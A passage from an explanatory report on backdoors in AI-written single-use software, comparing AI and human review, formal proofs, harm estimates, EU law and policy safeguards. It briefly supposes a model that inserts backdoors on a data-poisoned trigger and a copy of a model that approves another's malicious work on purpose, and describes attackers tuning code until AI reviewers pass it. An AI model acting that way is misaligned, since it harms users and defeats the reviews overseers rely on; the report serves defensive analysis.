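Flaws in popular packages also need coordinated fixes, which single-use code mostly avoids. Of the 1,596 vulnerabilities, Anthropic knew of only 97 that maintainers had fixed by 22 May, or about 6%. Many of the reports may have been recent, but the Open Source Security post argues that reporting a flaw and coordinating the fix has always taken far more work than finding it. A maintainer has to write an advisory, warn other projects and release a new version without giving attackers a head start. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million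 fund to help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

If an AI reviewer finds a flaw in the booking page, an agent can repair it that afternoon. The practice may have to tell its patients if somebody has already exploited the flaw, but it has no other users to coordinate with. However, the repair doesn't protect anyone else.

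### Is a second AI review a second reader?

Twelve AI reviews are as useful as twelve readers only if their mistakes are independent. If they always missed the same backdoors, all twelve would catch no more than a single review would.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer is likely to share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code if both come from the same family. The two models learned from much of the same material, so the reviewer may miss the mistakes that the first model made. Without a description of what the program should do, a reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself.

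Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten were code, and the others were tutorials and scripts for presentations. Claude reviewed them in a new conversation each time, without seeing how it had produced them, and so did GPT-5.4, from OpenAI:

| Reviews | Errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 |
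| Two by Claude | 64 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| One by each | 85 |

A second review by Claude found only eight more errors, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29 more. But the two models' reviews were not independent either. Together they found 85 errors, while independent reviews would have found about 96.

The benefit of using a different model is less certain than it looks in the table. GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two, so it may simply have been a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors, while one review by each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

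The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because a program matched the reviewers' comments to Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English. On the ten pieces of code, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that also penalises false alarms.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review helped Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but not Claude. The suggested explanation is that Claude had already checked its work carefully while writing it, so a further review found little. If so, the mistakes that remain in a good author's code are the ones its own reviews are least likely to catch.

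Repeating a review can still help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test on 1,000 pull requests in which combining several AI reviews raised a joint score for accuracy and completeness by up to 44%. Some of that gain may have come from discarding false alarms, which would make the reviews easier to use without catching more backdoors.

The mistakes that two excellent AI reviewers still make might overlap more than those of two mediocre ones. Song cites a study of more than 350 language models, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

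Shared blind spots matter more if the backdoor came from the model itself. If corrupted training data makes a model write malicious code in response to a trigger, another copy reviewing that code may respond to the same trigger. If a model acts against its users, a copy might approve its work on purpose. An AI reviewer from another company would be a better check, but Chowdhury and colleagues note that AI reviewers often come from the same provider as the agent that wrote the code.

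But even a model from a different company wouldn't be fully independent of the one that wrote the code. The same misleading documentation could lead both into the same mistake. The reviewing model may also accept a package name that the first one invented, since models from different companies often invent the same names.

### What a proof can rule out

Formal verification can establish that code has a stated property without relying on anyone to notice a flaw. Someone expresses the property mathematically, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the code has it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step.

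The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (2025) that he would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If a language model writes an invalid proof, a proof checker will reject it and the model can try again, so nobody has to read the proof, however long it is.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Claude then had to prove that certain crashes could not happen with any permitted input.

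A fuzz test can't try every input. Even a 100-byte input has roughly 10^241 possible values, and a backdoor that responds to only one of them could survive any realistic amount of testing. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, so they would rule out a hidden input that made the program crash.

The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, Claude proved that the program would finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that the proofs were about 180 million lines long and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

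This is a strong result about crashes, but a well-made backdoor doesn't cause crashes. Suppose the booking page has a function that checks whether someone may open a patient's record. It allows access if the person is that patient, but it also contains a backdoor that allows access if the username is "guest17".

Claude could prove that this function always answers yes or no and never crashes, even though guest17 can read every patient's record. Claude could not validly prove that the function answers yes only to the patient, and trying to would probably expose guest17, even if nobody had suspected a backdoor.

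The stronger property is also wrong, because the dentist and receptionist need to open records too. The practice might change it to "only the patient or a member of staff". The function could then satisfy the property even if another part of the program wrongly listed guest17 as staff, so somebody would also have to prove that the staff list was correct. None of these properties would stop the page from sending copies of the records to someone else.

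The guest17 condition breaks a rule about how the page should work but causes no obvious failure. Programmers call an accidental flaw of this kind a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. AI reviewers may therefore be most useful for finding the kind of backdoor that a no-crash proof doesn't cover.

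### Who checks the property?

As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right property to prove becomes a larger part of the work. Tolmach and Klaus warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that an AI may prove something true but useless. They work for a verification company, which benefits if people think choosing properties requires experts, but they give specific examples.

In one case, researchers asked an AI to express in mathematical language the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the power multiplies the result by nine. The AI required x to be a whole number without pointing this out, and no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

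A proof about the booking page could fail in the same way. If the property applied only to patients with a negative age, the page would satisfy it whatever the code did. The proof checker would accept the proof because it checks only the logic and has no information about what the dentist wanted.

Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which 89.5% of an AI agent's mathematical statements were in a valid form, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in properties that AI had written for programs. Using one AI to check another's properties therefore brings back the problem of shared blind spots.

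Mathematical proof favours shared code because many libraries follow public standards that experts have examined for years. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Everyone who uses that code can benefit from one proof, and anyone can check whether it covers the right thing. When code is written for a single dental practice, the dentist may be the only person who knows the rules for who can see which records.

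But even the dentist could probably check the rule "only the patient or a member of staff may open a record" more easily than three hundred lines of JavaScript. An expert, or an AI reviewer from another company, could check whether the mathematical version means the same thing. This would take much less reading than reviewing the code, though it would cover only the rules somebody thought to write down.

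A proof also depends on a description of the machine that runs the code. Anthropic and Theorem proved properties of the compiled programs, so they didn't have to trust the compiler that translates source code into machine instructions. They still had to assume that their descriptions of the processor and Linux were accurate. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) proposes that people name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

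In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that the company Cryspen had promoted as highly reliable. Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that, over a decade of verification projects, bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified parts of the code, while large verified parts had stayed free of them. Developers and users often found these bugs by reading and testing the code. Even if Cryspen is right, an attacker could put a backdoor in one of the unverified parts.

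Proofs can also catch bugs that AI reviewers miss. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs reports that verifying important parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. Trying to prove a property forces the author to deal with every case, whereas a reviewer can approve code without considering the case where it fails.

For some properties, the dentist may not need a proof. If the booking page should contact only the practice's database and its email service, a firewall can block every other address. Even if every reviewer missed the backdoor, it couldn't send patients' records directly to a stranger's server, though it could still misuse those two services.

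## What do these detection rates imply for rules on agent-written software?

Rules on agent-written software should account for how many people a backdoor can harm as well as how long it lasts. A malicious version of a popular package usually disappears within hours but can reach a huge number of computers first, while a backdoor in one practice's booking page might last for years but harm only that practice. The evidence supports limiting what generated programs can do, and tracing programs back to a faulty generator, more than it supports making a person read every line. European law mostly does not regulate code if its owner had it written for their own use.

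### Three hours or two years

Suppose attackers hijack a package that people download 600,000 times an hour, about as often as axios. The registry removes the malicious version after 3.1 hours, the median in Santos-Grueiro's sample of hijacks. By then, people have downloaded the package 1.86 million times. If 10% of those downloads are of the malicious version, it reaches 186,000 systems. If each system's owner deletes it a day later, the harm is 186,000 system-days, where one system-day is one day of attacker access to one system.

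Suppose coding agents write a million single-use programs, and one in 10,000 contains a backdoor. Each program has one reviewer, and reviewers miss 79% of the backdoors, so 79 of the 100 remain. If each program runs for two years, the harm is about 58,000 system-days, less than a third of that from the single hijack.

The one in 10,000, the two years and the one-day clean-up are guesses. The 79% comes from developers who reviewed a short piece of Java with an unfamiliar flaw. The 10% is based on arrayref, where slightly less than 10% of downloads were malicious. In the LiteLLM attack, 40–50% of installations were fetching the newest version, and using that share instead of 10% would make the hijack four or five times as harmful. But a build server may download the same package many times a day, so 186,000 downloads could represent far fewer systems.

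Changing the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Scenario | Systems reached | Days each is exposed | System-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular package, removed after 3.1 hours | 186,000 | 1 | 186,000 |
| The same package, removed after 30 minutes | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Package with 6 million downloads an hour, removed after 3.1 hours | 1.86 million | 1 | 1.86 million |
| Little-used package, 185 downloads over 33 days | 185 | 17.5 on average | 3,200 |
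| A million single-use programs, 1 in 10,000 with a backdoor | 79 | 730 | 58,000 |
| The same, but 1 in 1,000 with a backdoor | 790 | 730 | 577,000 |
| The same, 1 in 10,000, but replaced after 60 days | 79 | 60 | 4,700 |

A backdoor can do great harm even if it is removed quickly. The little-used package, whose figures come from coinbase-wallet-utils, stays up about 255 times as long as the popular one but does less than a fiftieth of the harm. The package with 6 million downloads an hour is modelled on semver, which compares version numbers and has just over a billion downloads a week. npm would have to remove a hijacked version of semver within about 19 minutes to keep it to 186,000 systems. Of the recently updated npm packages that Santos-Grueiro sampled, 28.4% had no downloads in the previous month, so a backdoor in one of those could stay there indefinitely without harming anyone.

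The million single-use programs would do as much harm as the first hijack if about one in 3,100 had a backdoor. Nobody knows the real rate, but the upper estimate from Churilov's data on invented package names is close, at one answer in 3,700.

System-days are a reasonable measure of harm for a backdoor that the attacker keeps using, for example to copy each new patient's details, but a poor one for malware that steals every password in its first minute, because the remaining two years add little harm. If we count systems instead, the hijack reaches 186,000 and the single-use backdoors reach 79. Almost one in four single-use programs would have to contain a backdoor to match the hijack.

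These averages also assume that backdoors appear in single-use programs independently. Suppose instead that a popular generator has a 1% chance of having a fault that puts a backdoor into 1% of its million programs. The expected number of backdoors is still 100, but there would usually be none and occasionally 10,000. After one review of each program, 7,900 would remain, and over two years they would cause about 5.8 million system-days of harm, three times as much as the semver hijack. A rule that made sense for scattered backdoors might do little about a fault like this.

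### What European law covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most software and connected devices that businesses supply in the EU. Whether it covers the dentist's booking program depends mainly on how the practice gets it:

| How the practice gets the program | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| The dentist has an agent write it for the practice's own use | No |
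| A firm sells it to the practice, which installs it on its own server | Yes |
| A firm runs it on its own servers and the practice uses it through a website | Usually not |
| The practice installs a free program from an unpaid open-source maintainer | Usually not |

The exemption for own use follows from the Act's focus on products placed on the market. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) gives the example of tools that a manufacturer develops for itself, and the law firm CMS applies the same reasoning to software that a company's IT team writes for internal use. The Act's introduction also exempts software that a public body develops only for itself.

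A firm that sells software isn't exempt just because it has only one customer. For a tailor-made product, the firm and the practice can explicitly agree to depart from only two requirements: delivering the program with secure settings and providing free security updates.

The Act therefore covers software only if it is supplied commercially, regardless of how many people use it or how much damage it could do. A hospital group could write a booking system for its own 40 clinics without coming under the Act, while a firm that sold the same system to one dentist would have to comply. Both the hospital group and the dentist would still have to protect patients' information under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

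The Act may cover a coding agent but not the code it writes, such as the booking page. A company that sells an agent for people to install on their computers is probably supplying a product under the Act. The Act also covers remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing, and this could include the AI model.

Most of the Act's requirements start on 11 December 2027. The Commission published non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A company that builds an open-source package into a product it sells isn't responsible for the package's own compliance, but it has to check the package with due care. Businesses that profit from shared code therefore have to do some of the work of examining it.

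Another law, a European Union regulation under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, does cover some in-house code. It applies to certain digital providers, such as cloud companies, and regulates how they work rather than what they sell. They must have rules for secure development, including for software they write themselves, and must test that software. They must also document changes to running software and, depending on the risk, test them before making them. These rules would apply to a cloud company that had an agent write an internal tool, but not to a dental practice that did the same.

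### A second person

A rule could require someone other than the person who ran the agent to approve its code. SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software from tampering, already has a similar rule at the highest level of its *Source* requirements. Two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected part of the code, including edits made during the review, and one of them can be the person who submits the change.

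SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer doesn't count. Under this definition, whether the person who runs an agent is an author or a reviewer depends largely on who submits the code. If that person submits it, someone else must review it. If the agent submits it, two people must review it, one of whom can be the person who ran the agent. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the person who ran the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes, and all of those would fail these requirements.

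SLSA allows an exception for "trusted robots", such as Dependabot, which an organisation may permanently allow to make changes without two reviewers. But no single person should be able to influence a trusted robot's code or identity, and a coding agent seems a poor fit because a stranger's text can change what it does. Treating a coding agent as a trusted robot would remove two-person review where the organisation may need it most.

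A second reviewer who is as good as the first and makes independent mistakes would raise the chance of catching the unfamiliar flaw from 21% to 38%. In the worked example, this would reduce harm from 58,000 system-days to 46,000 but would require a million more reviews. If sabotage were as hard to notice as in the experiment where 94% of developers missed it, two reviewers would catch it only 12% of the time.

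Two-person review was controversial within the SLSA community, and SLSA (2025) reported deferring it, though the *Source* requirements now include it. The rule is hard to apply to the many projects that have only one maintainer. In xz, it would have strengthened the case of the strangers pressing Collin to accept help, and the attacker who became his co-maintainer would have counted as one of the two trusted people.

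The rule makes the most sense for organisations that already have several developers and whose programs could do serious damage. A dentist would have to hire someone to approve every change, and might make fewer security fixes or ask a friend to approve them without reading them.

### A reviewer from another company

A rule could instead require a review by an AI model from a different company. In Yang and colleagues' test, a second model caught two thirds of the missed bugs. Even if it caught only half of the 79 backdoors that remained in the worked example, harm would fall to 29,000 system-days. At a few cents per review, this would reduce harm far more per dollar than adding a second person.

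The main objection to the rule is that attackers can buy the same reviews. Someone who wants to hide a backdoor can submit it to every popular reviewer, change it until they all approve, and then use it. The rule is better suited to catching backdoors that come from a fault in the generator, because nobody has adjusted those to get past the reviewers.

The practice would also have to send its code to a second company, and someone would have to act on the warnings. A different brand doesn't guarantee a different model, since a company can sell reviews by a model it rents from another company. A useful rule would specify which model does the review and prevent the agent that wrote the code from changing the reviewer's instructions or dismissing its warnings.

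### Well-used packages for critical parts

Rules could require coding agents to use established packages for functions where a mistake would be dangerous, such as encryption or password storage. More people run and examine those packages, and even some enthusiasts for generated code make an exception for cryptography.

"Well-used" needs a definition, because being on a public registry isn't enough. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, recommends checking that each package an AI suggests exists, then looking at its downloads, creation date and maintainer's history. These checks would probably catch a package registered last week under an invented name. Download counts alone would be a weak test, since attackers can inflate them. The number of established projects that depend on a package may be harder to fake.

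Favouring packages would increase exposure to hijacks, which do the most harm in the worked example when packages are popular. A cooldown and a lockfile would remove much of that extra risk. However, a general rule in favour of packages would bring back the small packages that developers have good reasons to replace. It seems sensible to generate a function that measures the width of a text window but import one that encrypts passwords.

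Packages also can't supply the rules of a particular business. An established login package can confirm which patient is logging in, but the generated code still has to decide which records that patient may see. The AI got a similar decision wrong in Bappy and colleagues' study. Somebody would need to check the few lines of the booking page that make this decision, whatever packages it used.

### Limits on what a program can reach

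Limits on access work even if nobody notices the backdoor. In the experiment with the sabotaged online shop, a firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have stopped the code from sending customers' data directly to an outsider.

Besides using a firewall, the dentist could limit what the booking page can read. The page needs appointment times and contact details but not patients' medical histories. If the histories are in a separate database that the page can't open, a backdoor in the page can't copy them without exploiting another flaw. In the worked example, this would make each system-day less harmful but wouldn't change the number of system-days.

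The agent also needs limits while it writes. OWASP warns that an attacker who controls an agent can do as much damage as one who controls a developer's computer. The security company ReversingLabs reports a proposal under which agents could read files by default and submit code in pull requests. They couldn't approve their own pull requests, add code directly to the main branch, retrieve passwords for running systems, or deploy anything.

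*SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's secure-development framework, suggests similar precautions for software development in general. These include giving developers' computers only the access they need, separating development systems from those in use, and minimising internet access. Organisations can adapt these suggestions to their risks. NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026.

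No study appears to have measured how much harm such limits prevent in generated programs. A backdoor could still misuse the access that the booking page needs. For example, it could email patients' details to an attacker unless the practice also restricted who could receive messages. And if the firewall blocks a new feature, someone who doesn't understand the error may turn the firewall off or ask an agent to do it.

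Even so, this seems the most promising rule for people who can't read code. The dentist can decide that the page should never access medical histories without understanding three hundred lines of JavaScript. A hosting company could block everything else by default and ask the dentist in plain language before allowing a new connection.

### Records of which generator wrote what

If researchers discover that a model has been adding backdoors, owners need to know whether it wrote their programs. The TODO Group (2026), an association of people who manage open-source work at companies, says that months after an agent's change is merged, an auditor or security team may ask which tools and models the agent used, what checks the code passed, and who approved it.

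Some open-source projects already record part of this. The Linux kernel's policy asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version, according to Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*. Fedora, another Linux project, uses a similar label. The kernel's policy also forbids agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify that a contributor has the right to submit the code, so a person remains responsible for the change.

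These labels are reliable only if people apply them honestly and tools don't alter them. Attested Delivery describes a label that credited an AI tool as a co-author, which software could change after the developer's last check. It recommends a separate label for AI so that nobody mistakes a tool for a human contributor. An attacker could still leave the label out, but that matters less if the fault is in the generator, since most of its users have no reason to hide that they used it.

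Other policies mainly address different problems. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation was drafting an AI policy, and a commenter in the discussion reproduced by OpenSSF (2026) suggested referring to the Linux Foundation's existing policy. He quoted its rule that contributors should confirm they have permission to use any copyrighted material in an AI tool's output, which might prevent a lawsuit but wouldn't help anyone find a backdoor.

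A useful record for single-use code would include the date, the coding tool, the model version that the server reported, the packages installed, and any rules files the agent read. The model's name alone might not be enough, because companies can change the model behind it. The tool could record all this automatically with almost no overhead.

Suppose all 79 remaining backdoors in the worked example come from a fault in one model, and researchers discover the fault after six months. If records let every owner find and repair the affected program within another month, the harm falls from 58,000 system-days to about 17,000. A second human reviewer would reduce the harm less, but the benefit of records depends on someone discovering the fault and on owners hearing about it. If the backdoors had unrelated causes, the records would help little.

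A public list of which model wrote which program could help attackers, because models repeat their accidental flaws. It would be safer for each program's owner to keep that record privately and for the model's maker to announce which versions and dates a flaw affects, as a car company does in a recall. The maker could also write to affected customers if it had kept their contact details.

### Somewhere to report suspicious code

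A shared reporting system could give single-use code some of the protection that popular packages get from having many users. Suppose a faulty generator has put the same backdoor into 10,000 programs, and each owner has a 1% chance per year of noticing it. On average, a particular owner would take 100 years to notice, but the first of the 10,000 would notice in about four days. If that owner could warn the others, it would matter much less that each owner is slow to find the backdoor alone.

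The Cyber Resilience Act has created part of such a system. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and about severe security incidents. The first report is due within 24 hours, according to Jones Day (2026), and the duty covers products already on the market.

However, the duty falls on manufacturers, and a dentist who finds strange code in a page written for the practice isn't one. The dentist also may not know whether anybody has exploited the code. The NIS2 regulation requires the digital providers it covers to give employees, suppliers and customers a simple way to report suspicious events. Makers of coding tools could offer something similar, with a button that sends the suspicious lines and the record of how the agent wrote them.

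Such a service would receive many false alarms. If one program in 10,000 has a backdoor and 19% have accidental flaws, which was DeepSeek-R1's usual rate in CrowdStrike's tests, there would be about 1,900 flawed programs for each one with a backdoor. Investigators would need to look for features that recur in reports from unrelated owners, such as the same unfamiliar address. They would also need to remove patients' details and business secrets before sharing anything.

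Better reporting could also provide the missing measurements of how long backdoors last in single-use code, but only if reports include the right dates. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA's new platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an actively exploited vulnerability. A reporting service for generated code should record when the agent wrote the code, when the program went into use, and when somebody first became suspicious.

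### Should it matter who wrote the code?

Many people who set security rules think the rules should depend on what a program could do, not on whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach. Its requirements are technology-neutral. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of each product, and it sets stricter checks for products such as smart door locks and baby monitors because a failure could endanger people.

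There are good reasons for this view. ReversingLabs notes that AI-generated code can contain the same vulnerabilities, logic errors and insecure settings as human code. A booking page that a freelancer wrote and nobody else read would have much the same problem as the agent's page. Most of the known backdoors in shared code also came from people. A rule that applied only to AI would have exempted the attackers behind xz if they had said they wrote everything by hand.

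It is also becoming difficult to say which code is AI-generated, because a person may rewrite half of an agent's function or ask an agent to tidy their own. If rules required an expensive review of AI-generated code, people would have a reason to deny using AI, which would make records of AI use less reliable.

Agarwal and colleagues give another argument for rules that don't single out AI. They used developers' articles and discussions to build a theory in which AI can make software better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises reviews. A rule based only on whether AI wrote the code would not account for either factor. But the theory comes from what developers say about their work, and the researchers offer it for others to test.

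The case for treating generated code differently is that many programs can share one faulty generator. Each of 10,000 booking pages may pose so little risk that, assessed alone, it would justify only light precautions. But if they all have the same backdoor, the combined risk is large, and no individual owner has a reason to consider it. Generated code also lets people deploy programs they couldn't have written and can't read, although that concern is as much about the owner's skills as about who or what wrote the code.

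Rules for programs could therefore depend on the damage they could do, while rules for generators depend on how many people use them. For an owner, the precautions might look like this:

| Program | What a backdoor could do | Precautions that seem worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A script that sorts the dentist's holiday photos | Copy or delete photos | No internet access, and a backup |
| The booking page | Copy patients' details or cancel appointments | Limits on access, a review by another company's model, and a record of the generator |
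| A booking system for 40 clinics | Do the same to far more patients | All of those, plus a second human reviewer and a trial in one clinic |

The maker of a popular code generator would have other duties, such as testing each new version, keeping old versions available for investigators, and warning customers about faults. These duties would be easier to enforce than rules for owners, because inspectors could visit a few large companies but not every small business with a web page.

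The makers could also build many of the owners' precautions into their tools. Few projects set a cooldown before Dependabot made it the default, and owners such as dentists are unlikely to follow a list of security instructions more reliably. A coding tool that limited access, recorded the model version and requested an outside review by default would protect people who had never thought about backdoors, and experts could still change the settings.
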